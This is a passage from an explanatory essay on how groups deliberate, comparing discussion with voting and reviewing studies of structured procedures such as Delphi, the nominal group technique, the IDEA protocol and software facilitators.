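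The researchers scored each opinion from 0 to 1 and looked for three kinds of change. Homogenisation meant a group's opinions became less spread out. Polarisation meant its average moved towards the nearer extreme. Domination meant its average moved towards the starting view of its advantaged members, whom the researchers defined by gender, education, income, or all three together.

| Change | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
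|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 reduction in standard deviation |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | 0.022 in the opposite direction, towards the middle |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | between 0.015 away from the advantaged and 0.008 towards them |

These average changes are tiny. If five people in a group of twenty each moved 0.1 towards the middle, the group's average would shift by 0.025, slightly more than the average shift in the polls. Individuals changed their opinions more, by about 0.2 on average. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further when members were compared by gender, education and income separately.

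The researchers would expect social pressure to produce all three changes regularly, so they infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments. The results are good evidence that such pressure did not dominate, but weaker evidence that participants reached better views. The prediction that good deliberation should produce each change about half the time assumes that life outside the poll pushes people towards extremes and towards the middle with roughly equal strength, which nobody has measured.

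The domination measure has its own limits. It can be written as

D = d × M₁ + (1 − d) × M₂

where d is the share of disadvantaged members, M₁ is how far their average opinion moves in the direction of the advantaged members' starting view, and M₂ is how far the advantaged members' average moves in that same direction. If half the group is disadvantaged and moves 0.2 towards the advantaged, while the advantaged move 0.2 towards them, D is zero. That is reasonable, since both sides compromised equally. But D is also zero if nobody moves, whatever happened in the conversation.

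Suppose a group is discussing whether to cancel a night bus. The wealthier members want to cancel it, and the poorer members want to keep it. The wealthier members spend the hour on parking and road repairs, and nobody asks the hospital cleaner how people get home from the late shift. If nobody changes their mind, a measure of final opinions will detect no domination, even though problems with participation and attention kept the group from hearing the fact most likely to have changed some minds.

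The measure also cannot distinguish deference from persuasion. D is positive whether better educated members persuade the others with better arguments or the others give way out of embarrassment. And because it captures only influence associated with broad social categories, it would probably miss a forceful person whose background was no different from anyone else's.

Other measures can fill some of these gaps. Siu found in 2009 that advantaged and disadvantaged participants in Deliberative Polls spoke for about the same length of time, unlike the men and women in some of the groups that discussed income distribution. Myers and Mendelberg describe another test, of whether a piece of information has the same influence no matter who introduces it, which comes closer to the norm of judging a reason on its merits.

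Deliberative Polls also differ from most political decision-making. They bring together a random sample of people, discourage shows of hands and do not ask the groups to decide anything. Members of a town council are not a random sample, they have to reach a decision, and they may later need one another's support. The polls show that discussion can take place without domination or polarisation, but they do not show how often these occur in a council.

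### Deliberation or a vote?

Given these risks, a group might do better to vote without talking. Estlund and Landemore see the two methods as complementary. They consider discussion better for solving problems, where members can improve a proposal, and majority voting faster and more accurate for pure prediction. In the experiment on political facts, however, the value of talking before a vote also depended on how many members were right to begin with.

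In *Deliberation and Group Disagreement*, Broncano-Berrocal and Carter argue that the question has no single answer because a group can have different epistemic goals. They compare pure deliberation with voting without communication on four of these goals.

| Goal | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| Reaching a true conclusion | Depends on the group and the conditions |
| Reaching the conclusion that members' best evidence supports | Neither always does better |
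| Understanding the issue | Deliberation |
| Epistemic justice, or not wronging anyone as a source of knowledge | Voting |

Broncano-Berrocal and Carter discuss a model by Hartmann and Rafiee Rad of how well groups find the truth. Members vote repeatedly, and after each round they adjust their beliefs in light of the others' votes, giving more weight to people they consider reliable. They gradually get better at judging who is reliable. Large groups in the model find the truth about as well as they would by an ordinary majority vote, and they also reach a consensus. But the model assumes that members disclose all their evidence before they start voting, which real groups seldom do. Neither deliberation nor voting helps if the members are poor judges. A society of people who believe the Earth is flat would probably reach that conclusion whether it debated or voted.

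The difference between discussing a decision and only voting on it is clearer in what members understand. If a council votes by secret ballot to close a school, its members may have chosen correctly without knowing one another's reasons. Discussion gives them a chance to learn those reasons. Without them, members will find it harder to explain the decision to parents or to recognise when circumstances have changed enough to reconsider it.

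Voting has the advantage over discussion for epistemic justice because a ballot counts the same whoever casts it. In a discussion, members can dismiss someone's testimony because of their accent, sex or job, which wrongs that person even if the group reaches the right conclusion. A silent vote avoids this, but it also prevents people from sharing what they know. The hospital cleaner, for example, could vote but couldn't tell the group about the night bus, even if the group needed that information.

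## Which procedures bring these conditions about?

A group can combine discussion with a secret ballot. The hospital cleaner could explain how people get home from the late shift before everyone votes. Researchers and organisations have devised many such procedures, which set rules for who speaks, when, and whether the others know whose opinion they are hearing. Most try to even out participation or weaken the effect of rank, while fewer try to change how members judge reasons.

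### A leader who draws out minority views

In 1952, Maier and Allen Solem gave groups of students a puzzle with the same sums as the stamp problem. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90, so he makes $20. Some groups had a discussion leader who made sure that people with minority opinions were heard, while others had only a silent observer.

Minorities with the correct answer had little influence in groups without a leader. According to Maier, a leader can protect people with minority views and give them more opportunity to persuade the rest, but the extra opportunity helps a minority only when the facts favour it.

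In *Group Dynamics*, a guide to classroom exercises, Forsyth uses the same puzzle and reports that a student with the right answer often needs at least one supporter before the group accepts it. This allows a rough estimate of how much a leader could help. If 30% of people can solve the puzzle alone, 83% of groups of five will include at least one solver, but only 47% will include two or more. A leader who made sure every lone solver got a proper hearing could raise the success rate from 47% to as much as 83%. If half of people can solve it, the possible gain is smaller, from 81% to 97%.

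Having the leader give a minority more time to speak suits puzzles, because listeners can check the minority's argument. On a forecast, the leader cannot tell which minority deserves more time, and the group may follow a persuasive speaker who is wrong.

Maier wanted leaders to manage the discussion without proposing or judging solutions. He wanted them to write every idea on a board, summarise what people had said and look for unspoken doubts. He also describes a simpler method, which is to ask a group for a second solution after it has settled on its first. When experimenters did this in groups with untrained leaders, the second solution tended to be better. Maier thought this was because the dominant member had already won and stopped pushing. The groups had also spent longer on the problem by then, which may have helped.

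### Private answers before discussion

If members write down their answers before anyone speaks, the first speaker cannot influence those answers, and the group can see at once whether it disagrees. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of American deaths caused by heart attacks. Some participants then discussed the questions online before everyone made a second private estimate. Discussion made the estimates more accurate. Because the second estimates were also private, nobody had to agree with another participant just to end the conversation.

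The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, goes further and removes the meeting altogether:

1. Each expert privately gives an answer, usually with reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone the answers and reasons without names.
3. The experts revise their answers privately.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle, then combines them.

The Delphi method mainly addresses status differences, because a junior analyst's reason is presented in the same form as a director's. It also requires everyone to contribute. But as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out, the experts never meet, so they depend on the facilitator to pass on important information.

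Collins's *Improving deliberation* cites a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of independent answers in 12 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would do better in 12 or more of 14 studies less than 1% of the time. The count does not show how large the improvements were.

An experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek suggests that the effects of procedure may be small. Collins reports that four groups of five students predicted the next month's sales at a campus shop from 14 months of figures. Each student first made a private forecast, and then the groups used one of four procedures.

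| Procedure | What the group did | Reduction in error compared with the average private forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Chose its best member and used that person's forecast | 7.5% |
| Delphi | Exchanged anonymous forecasts in rounds | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | Listed reasons why the average might be too high or too low | 1.3% |
| Consensus | Talked until it agreed | 0.8% |

The study had only 20 students and one kind of forecast, so the differences among the last three procedures mean little. The most informative result is that groups seemed to choose good forecasters as dictators, but the dictators then raised their error by 8.5% on average by moving their forecasts towards the group's average. Using the dictators' original forecasts would have been better, but that depends on the group knowing whom to choose, and experts' reputations were a poor guide to their accuracy in the workshops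 by Burgman and colleagues.

The nominal group technique keeps the meeting but controls who speaks when. Members first write down ideas in silence, then take turns reading out one idea each while a facilitator lists them and nobody debates them. After discussing the list to clarify it, members rank the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the rankings. The name is confusing because members of the "nominal groups" in psychology experiments never meet.

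The silent stage of the nominal group technique reduces production blocking because nobody has to hold an idea in mind while someone else talks. Taking turns keeps one person from using all the time. Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq, who developed the technique, reported in 1974 that it produced more ideas than ordinary discussion, though having more ideas does not guarantee that a group will make a better choice.

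A facilitator can also help members share what they know by asking for facts rather than preferences. If the three managers choosing a supplier each wrote down the one they preferred, all three would write B. If they instead took turns reading out facts about the suppliers, all six facts in favour of A would be on the board after a few rounds.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines private estimates with a live discussion. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used it to predict which findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, assessed 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate.

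For each finding, participants first worked alone, reading the claim and writing down their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that it had replicated, with their reasons. An online platform then showed the group everyone's estimates and reasons without names. A human facilitator led a discussion of about 15 minutes, encouraging people to express a range of opinions. Finally, everyone made a second private estimate, and the researchers averaged the second estimates.

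The platform hid names only until the discussion began, and people could then reveal their views by defending them. But the second estimate was private, so nobody had to give way in public. Facilitators also asked anyone who felt sure they already knew a replication's result to stay out of the discussion.

After the feedback and discussion, 20 of the 25 participants were more accurate on average across the 25 findings. Their average Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, fell by 0.03. Before the discussion, individuals' scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

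| Individual estimates after discussion | Number | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truth | 254 | 13 percentage points |
| Further from the truth | 121 | 11 percentage points |
| Unchanged | 250 | 0 |

From these figures, the net shift was (254 × 13 − 121 × 11) / 625, or about 3 percentage points towards the truth. Each finding either replicated or did not, so the truth was always 0% or 100%, and every estimate in a group was on the same side of it. The net shift therefore means that the groups' averages improved slightly, whereas convergence alone would have left them unchanged.

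The study cannot show whether the discussion caused the improvement. Participants also saw one another's estimates and reasons and had a second chance to think. Every group followed the full protocol, so the study had no comparison groups that skipped a step.

The average estimates fell on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Wintle and colleagues note that simple surveys had correctly classified between 58% and 86% of findings in earlier projects. Those projects used different findings, some of which may have been harder to predict, so it is uncertain whether the protocol is more accurate than a survey.

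### Assigned roles and real dissent

A group that agrees too soon can appoint a devil's advocate. Making criticism someone's duty supports a norm of critical discussion and protects the critic from seeming disloyal. Collins describes the evidence as mixed and dependent on context. In the experiment by Waddell and colleagues, the role improved decisions but also came with more personal conflict.

Listeners may discount an argument that they know the speaker does not believe. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely held a minority view, and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking. Nemeth argues more broadly that a persistent minority leads others to consider a question from several angles, including some that the minority never mentioned. This is valuable even when the minority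 is wrong. For example, the dissenters who helped some groups find the best pilot for an airline were themselves wrong. The experiments are stronger evidence about thinking than about decisions, because a group that produces more ideas does not necessarily choose better.

A group cannot produce real dissent on demand. If all three managers prefer B, none of them can sincerely argue for A. They could appoint one manager to look for A's strengths, and the others might then add the facts they had left out. Collecting answers privately before the meeting would show whether the group needs an appointed advocate. If members already disagree, the group can ask a real dissenter to speak first.

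A red team is a separate group with the task of defeating a plan. Collins reports some evidence that red teams help in mock trials and war games, but little that they improve group decisions in general. Another method is to tell the group what each member is an expert on. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues, this helped bring out facts that only one member knew. It gives members a reason to speak and the others a reason to ask them.

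### Should the leader speak last?

Leaders often hear that they should give their opinion last. This serves the condition about power, because group members cannot defer to an opinion they have not heard. The evidence for this advice is mostly indirect. Carrie Leana reported in 1985 that groups tended to adopt a leader's preferred solution if the leader stated it early. But her experiment, like the one by Flowers on the school crisis, compared leaders who pressed for a solution with leaders who invited ideas, so neither can isolate the effect of timing.

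Martin, Thomas and colleagues, in *When leaders are in the numerical majority or minority*, show how a leader's support can affect people's ratings of a proposal. They had 102 students read about a seven-person medical team choosing a treatment for a tumour. The students learned who supported a proposal to cut a path to the tumour and then use high-intensity rays, and then rated it from 1 to 9.

| Support for the proposal | Average rating, leader supports it | Average rating, leader does not |
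|---|---|---|
| Five of seven members | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Two of seven members | 4.7 | 6.3 |

The treatment was the same in every version, so the ratings depended on who supported it. A second experiment, with 56 students, added a better treatment that nobody on the team had proposed, which aimed weak rays from several directions so that they combined at the tumour. Students rated it more highly when the leader had sided with the minority, perhaps because an unusual alliance made them think harder about the problem.

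A leader who joins the majority early may therefore make its proposal look better than it is, which is a reason to wait. But this evidence comes from written scenarios with no discussion, and only 14 to 17 people read each version. A leader who speaks last can also seem wiser than they are, as late speakers did in the simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues.

### Software as a facilitator

Human facilitators are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the role. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published trials of a language model as a mediator, with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. The model drafted a statement that the whole group might support, members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56%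 of the time, and the groups became less divided. Participation was even because everyone had to write something, but members did not talk to one another. The trials measured agreement, and because the questions had no provable answers, they could not show whether the groups reached better conclusions. A statement that everyone can accept may leave out the point the group most needs to argue about.

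In 2020, Soomin Kim and colleagues tested a simpler chatbot in ordinary group chats. It kept track of time, prompted quiet members to contribute and organised people's opinions. Participation became more even in medium-sized groups, but the quality of the groups' output did not improve. The two projects show that software can raise agreement or even out participation, but not that it improves decisions. A hidden-profile task would test this better because researchers know its best answer.

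### Time and false agreement

Structured procedures take time. The IDEA groups spent about half an hour on each finding, which comes to two and a half hours of work for five people, plus the facilitator's time. That may be reasonable for choosing a supplier for the next five years, but not for a minor purchase. Armstrong, in *How to Make Better Forecasts and Decisions*, doubts that face-to-face meetings are effective for getting forecasts even from ordinary teams. For a simple estimate, it may be enough to average private answers collected by email, or the answers of several small groups.

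Maier warned that leaders who hurry a meeting can cut off useful discussion, but that a meeting that drags on can lead people to agree just so they can leave. Similarly, in a Delphi study that runs until everyone agrees, an expert who still disagrees in the fourth round may give way out of boredom, and the final answers will then look more certain than the evidence justifies. The IDEA protocol reduces this risk because it does not require agreement. Organisers using any of these methods can also publish the first private answers next to the final ones, so readers can see how much people disagreed before they influenced one another.

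### Holding back people who know the answer

A rule that restrains leaders also restrains those who have the right answer. Cammalleri, Hendrick and colleagues (1972) tested this in *Differential Effects of Democratic and Authoritarian Leadership Styles on Group Problem Solving*, using the puzzle about survivors on the Moon with cadets at the US Air Force Academy. They secretly gave every leader the correct ranking to memorise, then told half to steer their groups towards it and half to steer them towards the least accurate ranking possible. In each half, some leaders had to control the discussion and ignore other solutions. Others had to make sure that the group heard everyone's ideas, while still trying to steer it as instructed. They ran the experiment with 48 groups and repeated it a year later with 32.

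| Leader's style and the answer they promoted | Average group error, 1970 | Average group error, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling, correct answer | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Open, correct answer | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| Open, inaccurate answer | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| Controlling, inaccurate answer | 33.3 | 38.5 |

Controlling leaders produced both the best and the worst results. Open leaders limited the damage from an inaccurate answer but lost much of the benefit of a correct one. By these figures, controlling leaders would do better on average if they promoted the correct answer more than about 41% of the time in the first experiment, or 45% in the second.

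That threshold does not apply to ordinary meetings, because every leader in the experiment knew the official solution and either promoted it or steered the group away from it. Leaders of ordinary meetings are more likely to know about as much as everyone else. Cadets working alone had an average error of about 34, so a controlling leader of average ability would probably bring the group close to that. Groups with open leaders did better than 34 even when the leader was promoting a bad answer.

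Richey and Brosnan found that groups tended to follow their leader on a question that tests the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Having a leader helped when the leader was right and hurt when the leader was wrong. Saylor Academy's *More on Groupthink* cites a 2004 work by Smith concluding that groups with an expert present decide better under directive leaders.

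Maier suggested that leaders may supply information but must keep this separate from promoting a solution, so that the group can use their knowledge without being dominated by it. For example, a director who knows that supplier B is about to lose its export licence should tell the group at the start, so that the others can take it into account. The director can wait until the end to say which supplier to choose.
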